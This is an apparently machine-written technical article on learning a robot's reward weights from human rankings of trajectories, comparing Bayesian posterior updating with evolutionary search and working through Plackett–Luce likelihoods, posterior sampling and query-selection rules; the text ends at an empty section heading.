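# Learning a robot's reward function from human trajectory rankings: Bayesian posterior updating versus derivative-free optimisation

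## What a robot must learn from a ranking

Learning from trajectory rankings fits a robot's behaviour to one person's preferences. The person watches a few complete motions and ranks them, and the robot uses the ranking to infer what the person wants. For example, a robot arm handing someone a cup can move fast or slowly, hold the cup high or low, and approach from the front or the side. All of these motions deliver the cup, so the right one depends on the person receiving it.

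*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking study with 14 people and a six-jointed JACO arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. Participants viewed three motions on a screen, dragged them into order of preference and pressed a button to get three more. They could also ask to see the motion the robot currently predicted they would like best.

Two families of methods use these rankings to improve the robot's handovers. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over what the person might value and update it after every ranking. Derivative-free methods feed the ranking to an evolutionary search, which moves towards the motions the person ranked highest without modelling why the person preferred them.

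### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete robot behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. In the handover study, each trajectory was a list of 50 arm positions over nine seconds. The arm had six joints, so each trajectory contained 300 numbers, far too many for learning a person's preferences from a few dozen rankings. Researchers therefore summarise each trajectory by a feature vector Φ(ξ), a short list of numbers. An engineer can design the features by hand, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, or an algorithm can learn them from data. Dennler and colleagues learned theirs by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on 1,000 sampled handovers. The autoencoder reduced each handover to four numbers.

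The reward is the number that stands for how much the person likes a trajectory. Most of the work in this field takes it to be a weighted sum of the features:

$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The reward weights ω contain one number per feature, positive if the person wants more of it and negative if the person wants less. Dennler and colleagues defend the linear form by pointing out that the features can be as complicated as one likes. This moves the difficulty into the features, and a reward that leaves out something the person cares about stays wrong however many rankings the robot receives. In *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from preferences, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) give the more practical reason that the linear form keeps the probability calculations tractable.

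A small example will serve from here on. Describe a handover by two features, speed and height, both measured relative to an ordinary handover, so that zero means ordinary. Then consider three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Speed | Height | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | a fast handover at ordinary height |
| B | 0 | 1 | an ordinary speed, with the cup held high |
| C | −1 | 0 | a slow handover at ordinary height |

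A's reward is the weight on speed, B's is the weight on height, and C's is the negative of A's.

### Why people rank

A ranking query is a set of K trajectories that the person puts in order. With K = 2 it is a pairwise comparison.

A demonstration carries much more information than a ranking, since it shows what the person would have the robot do at every moment. However, Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists reasons why human demonstrations are often poor: steering a robot remotely is hard, the robot may have many joints to coordinate, and people's attention and memory are limited. Giving a numerical score requires no steering, but Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people find it hard to say how much reward a motion deserves. Bıyık and colleagues add that ratings are more demanding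 for people than comparisons and rankings are. People can usually say which of two handovers was better, even if they cannot say whether one merits a 6 or a 7.

Each ranking gives the robot little information. The answer to a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit. Three trajectories have six possible orders, so a full ranking of three carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and usually less, because the robot could have guessed part of the order. Longer rankings would carry more, but the person has to keep all the motions in mind, so Dennler and colleagues stopped at three. Because each answer carries so little, it matters a lot which trajectories the robot shows.

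### The probability of a ranking

People rank inconsistently. They misremember a motion, or two motions look much the same. A method that reasons about rankings needs a formula for how often a person with given weights would return a given order. The usual choice for two trajectories is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}$$

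Here ≻ means "ranked above", and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the better trajectory more reliably.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of picks: the person chooses a favourite from all K trajectories, sets it aside, chooses a favourite from the rest, and carries on until none is left. Each pick has a probability proportional to exp(βR), and the probability of the whole order is the product:

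$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta R(\xi_j)}}$$

Suppose three handovers have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and β = 1. The exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which add up to 5.367. The person picks the best handover first with probability 2.718 / 5.367 = 0.506. Two handovers remain, and the person picks the better of them with probability 1.649 / 2.649 = 0.622. The last pick is forced, so the correct order has probability 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.315.

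A random ordering would be correct one time in six, a probability of 0.167. A person with these rewards returns the correct order about twice as often, but still makes a mistake more than two-thirds of the time. The exact reverse order has a probability of only 0.070. With β = 4 and the same rewards, the probability of the correct order rises to 0.763.

Posterior methods need a formula of this kind to infer the weights behind an observed order, while search methods can do without one. In simulations of both, though, researchers commonly use the same formula to generate the answers of artificial people. Dennler and colleagues did this, so the posterior methods had an exactly correct model of their user, which isn't guaranteed with real people.

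### What rankings leave open

Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels from the fraction, so no number of rankings can reveal that constant. In the running example, a person who cares only about speed, with ω = (0.5, 0), gives A, B and C the rewards 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Each reward is 0.5 lower than in the calculation above, but the probability of the order A, B, C is still 0.315. The robot can therefore learn that A was the best of the three handovers without learning whether the person would call A good, since a person can also rank three bad handovers.

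Rankings also do not determine the scale of ω, for a different reason. In both formulas the weights appear only multiplied by β, so doubling ω and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A person who often swaps A and B may have a strong preference but rank carelessly, or may rank carefully but be nearly indifferent. The swaps are evidence about the product βω, but they cannot separate β from the scale of ω. Researchers therefore fix either β or the length of ω by convention. Dennler and colleagues omit β from the choice model, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

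The robot can choose well without knowing the reward's offset or scale, because adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward doesn't change which trajectory has the highest reward.

A more ordinary ambiguity arises when the person has been asked for too few comparisons. Suppose the person makes no mistakes and ranks A above B above C. The order shows that speed has a larger weight than height, and that the weight on height is larger than minus the weight on speed. Speed and height weights of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both fit, but a person with the first pair likes the cup held high and a person with the second dislikes it. One more comparison, between B and an ordinary handover at (0, 0), would distinguish them.

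### Recovering the weights and finding the best motion

Learning from a ranking can serve two goals, which are easily confused. The first is to recover ω, so that the robot knows how much this person values speed against height. The second is to find the trajectory that the person would like best. A robot with perfect weights achieves both if it can search its possible motions well. In practice the learned weights are imperfect, and a more accurate estimate of ω may not lead to a trajectory the person likes better.

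Alignment measures the first goal. It is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the true weights ω*:

$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{\omega \cdot \omega^*}{\|\omega\| \, \|\omega^*\|}$$

Alignment runs from −1 for opposite preferences to 1 for a perfect match. It ignores the length of both vectors, which is appropriate because rankings cannot determine the scale of ω. A method that keeps a distribution over ω reports the average alignment over it.

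Regret measures how well the robot meets the second goal. Let ξ* be the best trajectory under the true weights and ξ′ the best one under the estimated weights. Regret is R*(ξ*) − R*(ξ′), where R* is the true reward. This is the reward the person loses because the robot acted on its estimate, so zero is ideal.

If the person's true weights are (0.8, 0.6), then A, B and C are worth 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. A robot that estimates (0.6, 0.8) has an alignment of 0.96, but it hands over the cup in manner B and has a regret of 0.2. Another robot estimates (1, 0), which ignores the person's preference for height. Its alignment is only 0.8, but it picks A and has zero regret.

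Two estimates can be equally well aligned with the user's true weights and still differ widely in regret. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot that trades path length against jerkiness, with true weights of (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98, but on one planning problem their regrets were 0.08 and 0.52. When the goal was moved, the regrets were 0.17 and 0, so the second estimate became the better one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that no alignment below 1 bounds the regret, because the best trajectory can change abruptly with the weights. A small shift in ω can send the robot round the other side of an obstacle, while a large shift elsewhere can leave its path unchanged.

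The worst case may be rare, so they also drew random users and random estimates in three simulated robot tasks and correlated alignment with the share of the attainable reward that the robot collected. The average correlations were between 0.41 and 0.45, but results varied widely across users and problems. Alignment is therefore only a weak guide to good behaviour. Because the estimates were drawn at random, these figures may not hold for the estimates that a learning method reaches after many rankings.

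Regret, by contrast, applies only to the situation in which it was measured, so a robot with zero regret in one kitchen can do badly in the next. A learned reward can also have low error on its training data and still lead to behaviour with high regret, as *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025).

Whether to measure error in the weights or regret depends on what the weights are for. The 2026 paper *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* reports both, and treats errors in the weights as a problem when someone reads them as a statement of what a person finds important. For decisions, it averages regret over many situations and divides by the average range of utility at stake, since a robot cannot lose much where all the options are nearly alike. It also reports the worst case. For a cup handover, regret more closely matches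 what the person experiences. Accurate weights are useful when the robot must apply a person's preferences to new objects and rooms.

Dennler and colleagues proposed a newer measure, query quality, to track the teaching process itself. Query quality is the average true reward of the trajectories in a query. For the person with weights (0.8, 0.6), a query of A, B and C has a quality of 0.2, and a query of A and B alone has a quality of 0.7. The measure is relevant to the second goal because rising quality means that the robot is showing motions closer to the best one. It does not test how well the robot has learned the weights, because a query made up of poor motions can still be very informative. Dennler and colleagues average all three measures over the whole run of rankings, so methods that learn early score better.

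All of these numbers require ω*, so researchers can compute them only for simulated people, whose ω* is known. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) discusses a substitute, the probability that the learned model assigns to the person's actual answers. Researchers can use this probability to compare two methods, but it doesn't directly show whether the robot behaves well. Dennler and colleagues relied on questionnaires in their study with the JACO arm.

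### The two families

The posterior family models the person's reward explicitly. It starts with a distribution over the weights ω and, after each ranking, uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that make the observed order likely. An early relative is APRIL (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), designed with swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour but can still tell which attempt went better. The robot demonstrates a policy (a rule for choosing actions), the expert ranks the result against the best attempt so far, and the robot refits a linear utility and looks for a new policy to show. APRIL's rule for choosing that policy comes from Bayesian work, but APRIL keeps no full posterior and approximates the rule with support vector machines, which find weights that separate winners from losers by the widest margin.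 Sadigh and colleagues (2017) kept a distribution over the weights. Their system composed pairs of driving trajectories for a person to compare, and chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of possible weights as it could.

The search family comes from interactive evolutionary computation, in which a person's judgement replaces the numerical score that an evolutionary algorithm normally maximises. The algorithm proposes a batch of candidates, the person ranks or selects among them, and the algorithm generates the next batch to resemble the ones the person preferred. In robotics the usual algorithm is CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), which draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and needs only their order to move that distribution. Dennler and colleagues cite earlier uses of CMA-ES with people's pairwise choices, in robot navigation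 around people and in the design of touch-based (haptic) feedback.

Akrour and colleagues made an early comparison of the two approaches by running CMA-ES as a baseline for APRIL. On two simulated problems, driving a car up a mountain and dosing a cancer drug, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. CMA-ES did not catch up within the rankings allowed. This is weak evidence about a search over two or four features, since the policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 parameters. It does show a benefit of modelling the reward, because APRIL could screen many candidate policies against its learned utility before showing one to the expert.

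Search methods are used to find the best motion, since they have no weights to report. Posterior methods are not always used to learn the weights for their own sake. Akrour and colleagues wanted a competent policy and cared about an accurate utility only as a means to that, and the library of Bıyık and colleagues includes two query-selection rules designed to find the best trajectory rather than the reward behind it.

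## Updating a probability distribution over reward weights

Let the prior b₀(ω) be the robot's distribution over reward weights before the person ranks anything. Suppose the person then answers queries Q₁, …, Q_t with the orders r₁, …, r_t. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a weight vector ω is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a person with those weights would give these t orders.

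The joint probability of many rankings would be hard to model, so posterior methods assume that rankings are independent given ω. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, state this as the assumption that each answer depends only on the current query and the person's weights. The joint probability then splits into one Plackett–Luce term per ranking:

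$$b_t(\omega) \propto b_0(\omega) \prod_{s=1}^{t} P(r_s \mid Q_s, \omega)$$

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its integral over all ω for the probabilities to add up to 1. Because the terms multiply, the robot can process one ranking at a time, using the last posterior as the next prior, and the order of the rankings does not affect the result. The robot chooses its queries based on earlier answers, without access to ω, so its choices are not evidence about ω and do not distort the result.

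People can violate the independence assumption. Someone who decided during the early queries to rank the fastest trajectory first may keep applying that rule out of habit. The update then treats each repetition as independent evidence, and the posterior becomes narrower than it should be.

### A worked update

In the running example, handover A is fast, B is high and C is slow. Here β = 1, and the robot considers only three weight vectors, each with a prior probability of one third. A person with ω = (2, 0) wants speed, one with (0, 2) wants the cup held high, and one with (−2, 0) wants a slow handover. The actual person ranks B first, then A, then C.

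Under (2, 0) the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 0 and −2, and their exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 0.135. The person picks B first with probability 1 / 8.524 = 0.117. A then beats C with probability 7.389 / 7.524 = 0.982, so the whole order has probability 0.115. The same steps for the other candidates give:

| Candidate ω | B picked first | A before C | Likelihood of B, A, C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
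| (2, 0) | 0.117 | 0.982 | 0.115 | 0.226 |
| (0, 2) | 0.787 | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.770 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The equal priors cancel, so each candidate's posterior is its likelihood divided by 0.511, the sum of the three likelihoods. One ranking almost rules out a person who wants a slow handover, but not one who wants speed, because such a person would put B first by mistake about one time in nine.

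A second ranking multiplies these posteriors by new likelihoods. If the person sees the same three handovers and again answers B, A, C, the probability of (0, 2) rises to 0.921 and that of (2, 0) falls to 0.079. If the person answers A, B, C instead, the likelihood is 0.763 under the speed-favouring weights (2, 0) and 0.094 under (0, 2). The posterior then shifts to 0.704 for (2, 0) and 0.296 for (0, 2).

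Neither candidate fits that pair of answers well. A person with weights (1.41, 1.41), who values speed and height equally, would give each of the two orders with probability 0.459. The pair then has probability 0.210, compared with 0.088 under (2, 0) and 0.037 under (0, 2). Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the candidates in the prior, so practical methods let ω vary continuously.

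### Why the posterior has one peak

For a linear reward, the logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of an order ξ₁ ≻ … ≻ ξ_K is

$$\log P = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \beta\, \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi_i) - \log \sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta\, \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi_j)} \right]$$

This function of ω is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The first term in the bracket is linear in ω. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Its second derivative along any direction v is β² times the variance of v·Φ over the trajectories still available, with each trajectory weighted by the probability that the person picks it. A variance cannot be negative, so the second term is convex. A linear function minus a convex one is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so the result holds for any number of rankings.

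For each pick, the slope equals β times the difference between the chosen trajectory's features and the average features of all the trajectories still available. Starting from ω = (0, 0), the ranking B, A, C contributes (0, 2/3) from the first pick and (1, 0) from the second. The total, (1, 2/3), points towards a person who likes both speed and height, which none of the three candidates above does.

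A prior is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, as it is for a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over all weight vectors of length at most 1. Adding the log-prior to the concave log-likelihood gives another concave function, so the posterior cannot have two separate peaks. Simple hill climbing therefore finds the most probable weights from any starting point, and a sampler never has to jump between isolated regions of high probability. Sadigh and colleagues used a log-concave distribution over the weights and derived a bound on the number of iterations their method needs to converge.

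The single peak can still be a flat ridge. If the person only compares A with C, which differ only in speed, the rankings provide no evidence about the weight on height, so the prior determines it. The likelihood may also have no maximum. When some ω is consistent with every ranking, scaling it up keeps making those rankings more probable, so without a prior the fitted weights grow without bound.

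The guarantee also depends on the model. Some researchers fix the length of ω at 1, which confines it to the surface of a ball. That surface is not convex, so a posterior on it can have several peaks. The guarantee does not hold for a neural-network reward, which is not linear in its parameters, or for a model in which the rankings come from several people with different weights.

### Computing the posterior

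The product of the prior and the likelihood is easy to compute for any single ω, but its integral over all ω has no simple formula. With two features, a computer can evaluate the product on a grid. At ten grid points per feature, four features need 10,000 evaluations and 32 features need 10³², so most methods draw samples or approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm draws samples by taking a random walk through the space of weights. From the current ω, it proposes a nearby ω′ and divides the posterior at ω′ by the posterior at ω, which cancels the unknown integral. If this ratio is at least 1, the walk moves to ω′; otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio. For the three candidates above, a proposed move from (0, 2) to (2, 0) is accepted with probability 0.115 / 0.393 = 0.29, while the reverse move is always accepted. In the long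 run, the walk visits (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the ratio 0.226 to 0.770, which matches their posterior probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues sample their posterior this way.

Evaluating each proposal takes little computation, with thirty rankings of four trajectories and 32 features needing 3,840 multiplications. But the random walk needs many proposals because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. With more features, a random step is more likely to leave the region of high probability, so the steps have to be smaller and the walk takes longer to cross the posterior. Each new ranking changes the posterior, and the robot usually runs the walk again.

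Importance sampling avoids the rerun. The robot draws a fixed set of weight vectors from the prior and assigns each a share of the probability. After each ranking, it multiplies every share by the likelihood of the ranking under that vector, then rescales the shares to add up to 1, as in the table. This requires one likelihood evaluation per weight vector per ranking.

The weakness of using samples is that the probability soon concentrates on a few of them. This is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the samples' probabilities. In the worked example, three equally probable samples have an effective sample size of 3, which falls to 1.55 after the first ranking and 1.17 after a second, identical ranking. Practitioners respond by copying the probable samples, discarding the rest and slightly perturbing the copies, often with a few Metropolis–Hastings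 steps.

Reweighting samples cannot put probability where there are none, and samples near the true weights become much rarer as features are added. Of 10,000 weight vectors drawn in random directions, about 190 will have an alignment above 0.9 with the true weights when there are four features, and about five when there are eight. With sixteen features there will almost certainly be none, because only one random direction in 2.3 million is that close.

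The third option, the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. The robot finds the posterior's peak and uses the curvature there to set the Gaussian's spread. With a standard Gaussian prior and the single ranking B, A, C, Newton's method, which uses both slope and curvature, moves from (0, 0) to (0.38, 0.55) in one step and to (0.40, 0.55), very near the peak, in two. The curvature at (0, 0) gives standard deviations of about 0.61 for the speed weight and 0.90 for the height weight. The ranking narrows the speed weight more because A and C differ by two units in speed.

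A Gaussian over the weights of d features needs a d × d covariance matrix, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations, which is trivial for 32 features. However, after a few rankings the true posterior is often lopsided, because each comparison mostly rules out weights on one side of the space, and a symmetric Gaussian cannot match that shape. The fit improves as informative rankings accumulate.

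Researchers still use samples to approximate the posterior. The *APReL* library of Bıyık and colleagues does this, and so does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which also changes the likelihood by giving each query its own rationality coefficient. It sets the coefficient before the robot asks the query, based on which features the person is likely to attend to.

More features also make the reward harder to learn, regardless of computation. Dennler and colleagues had simulated users rank four trajectories in each of 30 queries, which were chosen by information gain. Alignment, averaged over the run, was 0.928 with four features, 0.849 with eight, 0.606 with 16 and 0.374 with 32. Thirty such rankings provide at most 138 bits of information, or about 34 bits per weight with four features and about four with 32, so part of the decline reflects a shortage of evidence. The choice of queries also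 contributed, because the same Bayesian update reached 0.517 with 32 features when another rule chose them. The experiment did not vary the method of computing the posterior, so it does not show how much the approximation reduced accuracy.

### From weights to a motion

After the update, the robot still has to find a trajectory with a high reward. If the reward is linear, the robot can maximise expected reward using only the average of ω over the posterior, because the average of ω·Φ(ξ) equals the average ω times Φ(ξ). In the worked example, the average weights after one ranking are (0.44, 1.54), which give A, B and C expected rewards of 0.44, 1.54 and −0.44. The most probable candidate, (0, 2), would have rated A and C equally, although the person ranked A above C.

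The same average gives an expected reward of 1.98 for a handover that is both fast and high, with features (1, 1). This is higher than the expected reward for B, even though the person has never seen such a motion. Extrapolating like this is a major reason to model the reward, but it is also a source of error, because maximisation favours motions whose reward the model overestimates.

A planner searches for a good sequence of actions in one situation. A policy learner, such as the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains in simulation to produce a rule for acting in many situations. Either can take far more computation than the Bayesian update. When Bıyık, Losey and colleagues asked people to compare motions optimised under two learned rewards, they left out the Fetch robot arm because its large action space made the optimisation prohibitively slow.

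Looking up the best trajectory in a stored dataset takes much less computation, just one multiplication of weights and features per trajectory, but the robot can do no better than the best motion in the set. *APReL* uses a predefined trajectory set in this way for one of its query rules that would otherwise need a planner. In four simulated tasks, Dennler and colleagues likewise replaced each point their algorithms proposed in feature space with the nearest trajectory they had already collected.

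All of this assumes the robot can compute a trajectory's features before executing it. This assumption fails when the features describe what happens to the person. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) learns two models together for this case. One infers an individual's reward from preferences over human outcomes, and the other predicts which outcomes a control policy will produce. Selecting the final policy requires both models.

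### Starting from a demonstration

A uniform prior wastes early questions on weights that nobody would hold. DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced, starts the belief from demonstrations instead. The person first steers the robot through the task once or a few times. DemPref treats each demonstration ξᴰ as a noisy attempt to maximise the reward and sets

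$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\xi^D} \Phi(\xi^D)\Big)\, P(\omega)$$

where P(ω) is uniform over weight vectors of length at most 1 and βᴰ is a separate rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The 2020 journal version by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues sets βᴰ to 0.02, against an implicit 1 for comparisons, which limits how far a clumsy demonstration can tilt the belief. The exponent is linear in ω, so this prior is still log-concave. It is not an exact application of Bayes' rule, however. The probability of a demonstration should also contain a sum over every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. That sum depends on ω, and the formula drops it.

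Palan and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users on a driving task, a lunar lander and a simulated Fetch arm. With one demonstration, DemPref reached in ten comparisons the alignment that, without a demonstration, took 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in the lander task and 20 on the Fetch arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one improved alignment in the lander task, but in driving it helped only early on. On the Fetch arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations on the arm, which concentrated the prior around the wrong weights, so that later comparisons were first needed to correct it.

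On the driving and lander tasks, the Plackett–Luce update, which used full rankings, learned faster than an update that used only the person's favourite, with either three or five trajectories per query. Ranking three trajectories worked as well as choosing the best of five.

Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and once with a Bayesian method, using five demonstrations and no comparisons. PPO trained a policy on each learned reward, and the participants watched the results in a rearranged scene. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained from demonstrations alone often did not reach for the goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

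The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. It provides less evidence about adding demonstrations to comparisons, since nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the system to generate each query.

### Cheap updates on learned features

Learning from rankings takes less computation than learning from demonstrations, which becomes important with images and neural networks. To judge how probable a demonstrated action is, standard Bayesian methods must first work out the best behaviour under each proposed reward. Rankings avoid this step because their probability can be calculated from the proposed rewards of just the trajectories the person saw.

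Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used this in a method called Bayesian REX. They tested it on Atari games instead of robots, with 12 recordings of mediocre play per game and all 66 pairwise preferences among them. The preferences came from the true scores, so they contained no human mistakes. Bayesian REX first trains a network to summarise each game frame in 64 features, both on the preferences and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next frame. It then freezes the network and learns only a linear function from those features to reward.

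Freezing the network makes the update fast. The features of a trajectory are the sum of the features of its frames, so the computer passes each recording through the network once and stores the total. Scoring all the recordings under each proposed set of weights then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas the standard Bayesian method for demonstrations needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample.

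PPO then trained a policy on the average reward over the posterior, and the policy's average score beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout it scored 391, against 32 for the best recording. Training on the most probable reward instead lowered the score in Enduro, a racing game, from 488 to 135, but raised it slightly in Beam Rider.

Brown and colleagues also used the posterior to look for behaviour that exploits errors in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, they tested a policy that did nothing until the game timed out. Its true score was 0, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best ordinary policy they tested. The learned reward function apparently added a little for every frame survived. The spread of the posterior revealed the problem. At the 5th percentile, the idle policy's predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary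 one.

This check was less reliable in Breakout, where the idle policy had a 5th percentile of 1.0, slightly better than the 0.5 of a weak but genuine player. The policy that scored 401 looked far riskier, at −370, because no recording had shown play that good. Ranking one new recording each from the idle policy and the high-scoring policy, then running the update again, put them in the right order. A wide posterior indicates behaviour unlike anything ranked so far, which can be excellent or useless.

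*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends the posterior beyond the last layer of a neural reward network. It keeps a Gaussian over 200 numbers that jointly adjust all the network's parameters. These numbers measure movement along the directions in which the parameters tend to move during a short round of ordinary training on a small set of labelled comparisons. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the Gaussian, treating each answer as one measurement. The filter approximates the Bradley–Terry model by a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps the posterior Gaussian, and it updates without revisiting old answers.

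On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the filter predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as training an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as Metropolis-style sampling of the last layer, the approach closest to Bayesian REX, which needed more than a thousand steps after every new answer. In the main tests, simulated annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry model supplied the labels. With labels crowd-sourced from many people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, though Zhou and Biyik intend theirs mainly for learning from one person. The Gaussian also assumes a single peak, which is not guaranteed because a neural reward lacks the necessary concavity. The better posterior did little to improve behaviour in these tests, as policies trained on the rewards from all the active methods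 performed about equally well, level with or slightly below a policy trained on the true reward.

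## Choosing which trajectories to show when a posterior is kept

A robot that keeps a posterior can use it to choose its next query. It scores many candidate sets of trajectories by how much it expects to learn from the person's answer, then shows the set with the highest score. Ideally, it would plan the whole series of queries, allowing for every answer the person might give. Bıyık and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general solution is known. Practical methods are therefore greedy, choosing the best next query without planning later ones, and they differ in how they measure what the robot learns.

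### Volume removal

The driving system of Sadigh and colleagues chose its queries with a rule called volume removal. A Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by a likelihood below 1, so the total probability shrinks until the robot rescales it. Volume removal picks the query with the largest expected shrinkage.

Let p(r) be the probability that the robot gives to answer r before asking, averaged over the posterior. If the person answers r, the total falls from 1 to p(r). The expected volume removed is therefore

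$$V(Q) = \sum_r p(r)\,[1 - p(r)] = 1 - \sum_r p(r)^2, \qquad p(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[P(r \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

V is largest when all answers are equally likely under the robot's posterior, and for a pairwise comparison that maximum is 1/2. Maximising V works well if the person never makes mistakes, because each answer then eliminates every weight vector that disagrees with it, and an even split eliminates half the probability whichever way the person answers.

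When answers are noisy, the rule can favour a query that provides no information. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that a query containing identical trajectories achieves the highest possible score. A person shown the same handover twice can only guess, so each answer has probability 0.5 under every weight vector ω, and V is 0.5. Bayes' rule halves the probability of every weight vector, and rescaling then doubles it, so the posterior does not change.

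Another query might split the weight vectors into two equally probable halves. The person picks the first trajectory with probability 0.95 under one half, and the second trajectory with probability 0.95 under the other. The robot again expects each answer with probability 0.5, so V is again 0.5, although the robot would learn a lot from this answer.

Queries with nearly identical options cause the same trouble in practice. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s considered equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. The answer would halve the range, but nobody can judge the difference by eye. Volume removal had still worked reasonably well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the optimisation is difficult, so the search for the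 best query tends to stop at a local optimum, which is often more informative than the global one.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about ω. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The expected reduction is the entropy of the current posterior minus the average entropy of the posterior after the answer:

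$$I(\omega; r \mid Q) = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\omega \mid r, Q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega,r}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\omega \mid r, Q)}{P(\omega)}\right]$$

Entropies over many continuous weights are awkward to compute. By Bayes' rule, however, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(r | Q, ω) / p(r). Substituting this and separating the two logarithms gives

$$I(\omega; r \mid Q) = H(r \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(r \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

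Both entropies now concern the answer, which has two possible values in a pairwise comparison and K! in a full ranking. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew ω, because the person answers inconsistently. A good query therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily.

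For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the information gain is 0. For the query with the 0.95 split, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

The two rules can also disagree about ordinary queries. In the running example, the ranking B, A, C left probabilities of 0.226 for the weights (2, 0), 0.770 for (0, 2) and 0.004 for (−2, 0). The possible next comparisons then score as follows, with entropies in bits:

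| Next query | Volume removed | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy given ω | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| A and B | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| B and C | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Even without the duplicate, volume removal would choose A and C. The robot cannot predict which one the person will pick, mainly because the person probably cares only about height and would choose at random between a fast and a slow handover at the same height. Comparing A with B yields twice as much information.

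The robot can estimate information gain from the same posterior samples as volume removal, with the same order of computation. But the estimate depends on the choice model, so if that model has the wrong rationality coefficient, the robot will misjudge which questions the person finds easy.

### Greedy choices and when to stop

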